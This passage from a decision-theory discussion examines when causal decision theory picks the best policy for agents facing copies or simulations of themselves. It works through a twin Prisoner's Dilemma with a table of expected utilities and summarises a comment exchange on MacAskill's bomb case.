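The two conditions in the last row are mild. An agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of itself if that copy might exist, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to choose it too. It must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The positive results assume that random choices are independent of one another once the policies are fixed. The main results cover agents who cannot vary their acts with what they observe.

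These results show that the best policy is among those CDT allows, but CDT may allow others too. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's cooperation adds 3 to Dorothea's payoff, and Dorothea's own cooperation subtracts 2 from it. On each occasion, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6.

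| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her *ex ante* expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

CDT permits all three policies, though the last is the best possible and the second is the worst. If Dorothea expects to defect, no single act of cooperation seems worthwhile to her, because changing one simulation's choice would not change the majority. Choosing among whole policies would lead her to 0.88, but once she expects to follow any of the three, CDT gives her no reason to switch.

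The approach also requires a simulated agent to care about what happens to the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's critique applies this point to the version of the bomb case in which the simulation sees a bomb. Someone who cares only about their own experiences can reason that if they are a simulation, they will cease to exist whatever they choose, and if they are real, the left box will kill them. They should therefore take the right box. Another reader objects that before looking, this person would have wanted to bind themselves to go left. The first commenter replies that the person did not bind themselves, and sees no way to fault their choice without showing that such selfish values are mistaken.
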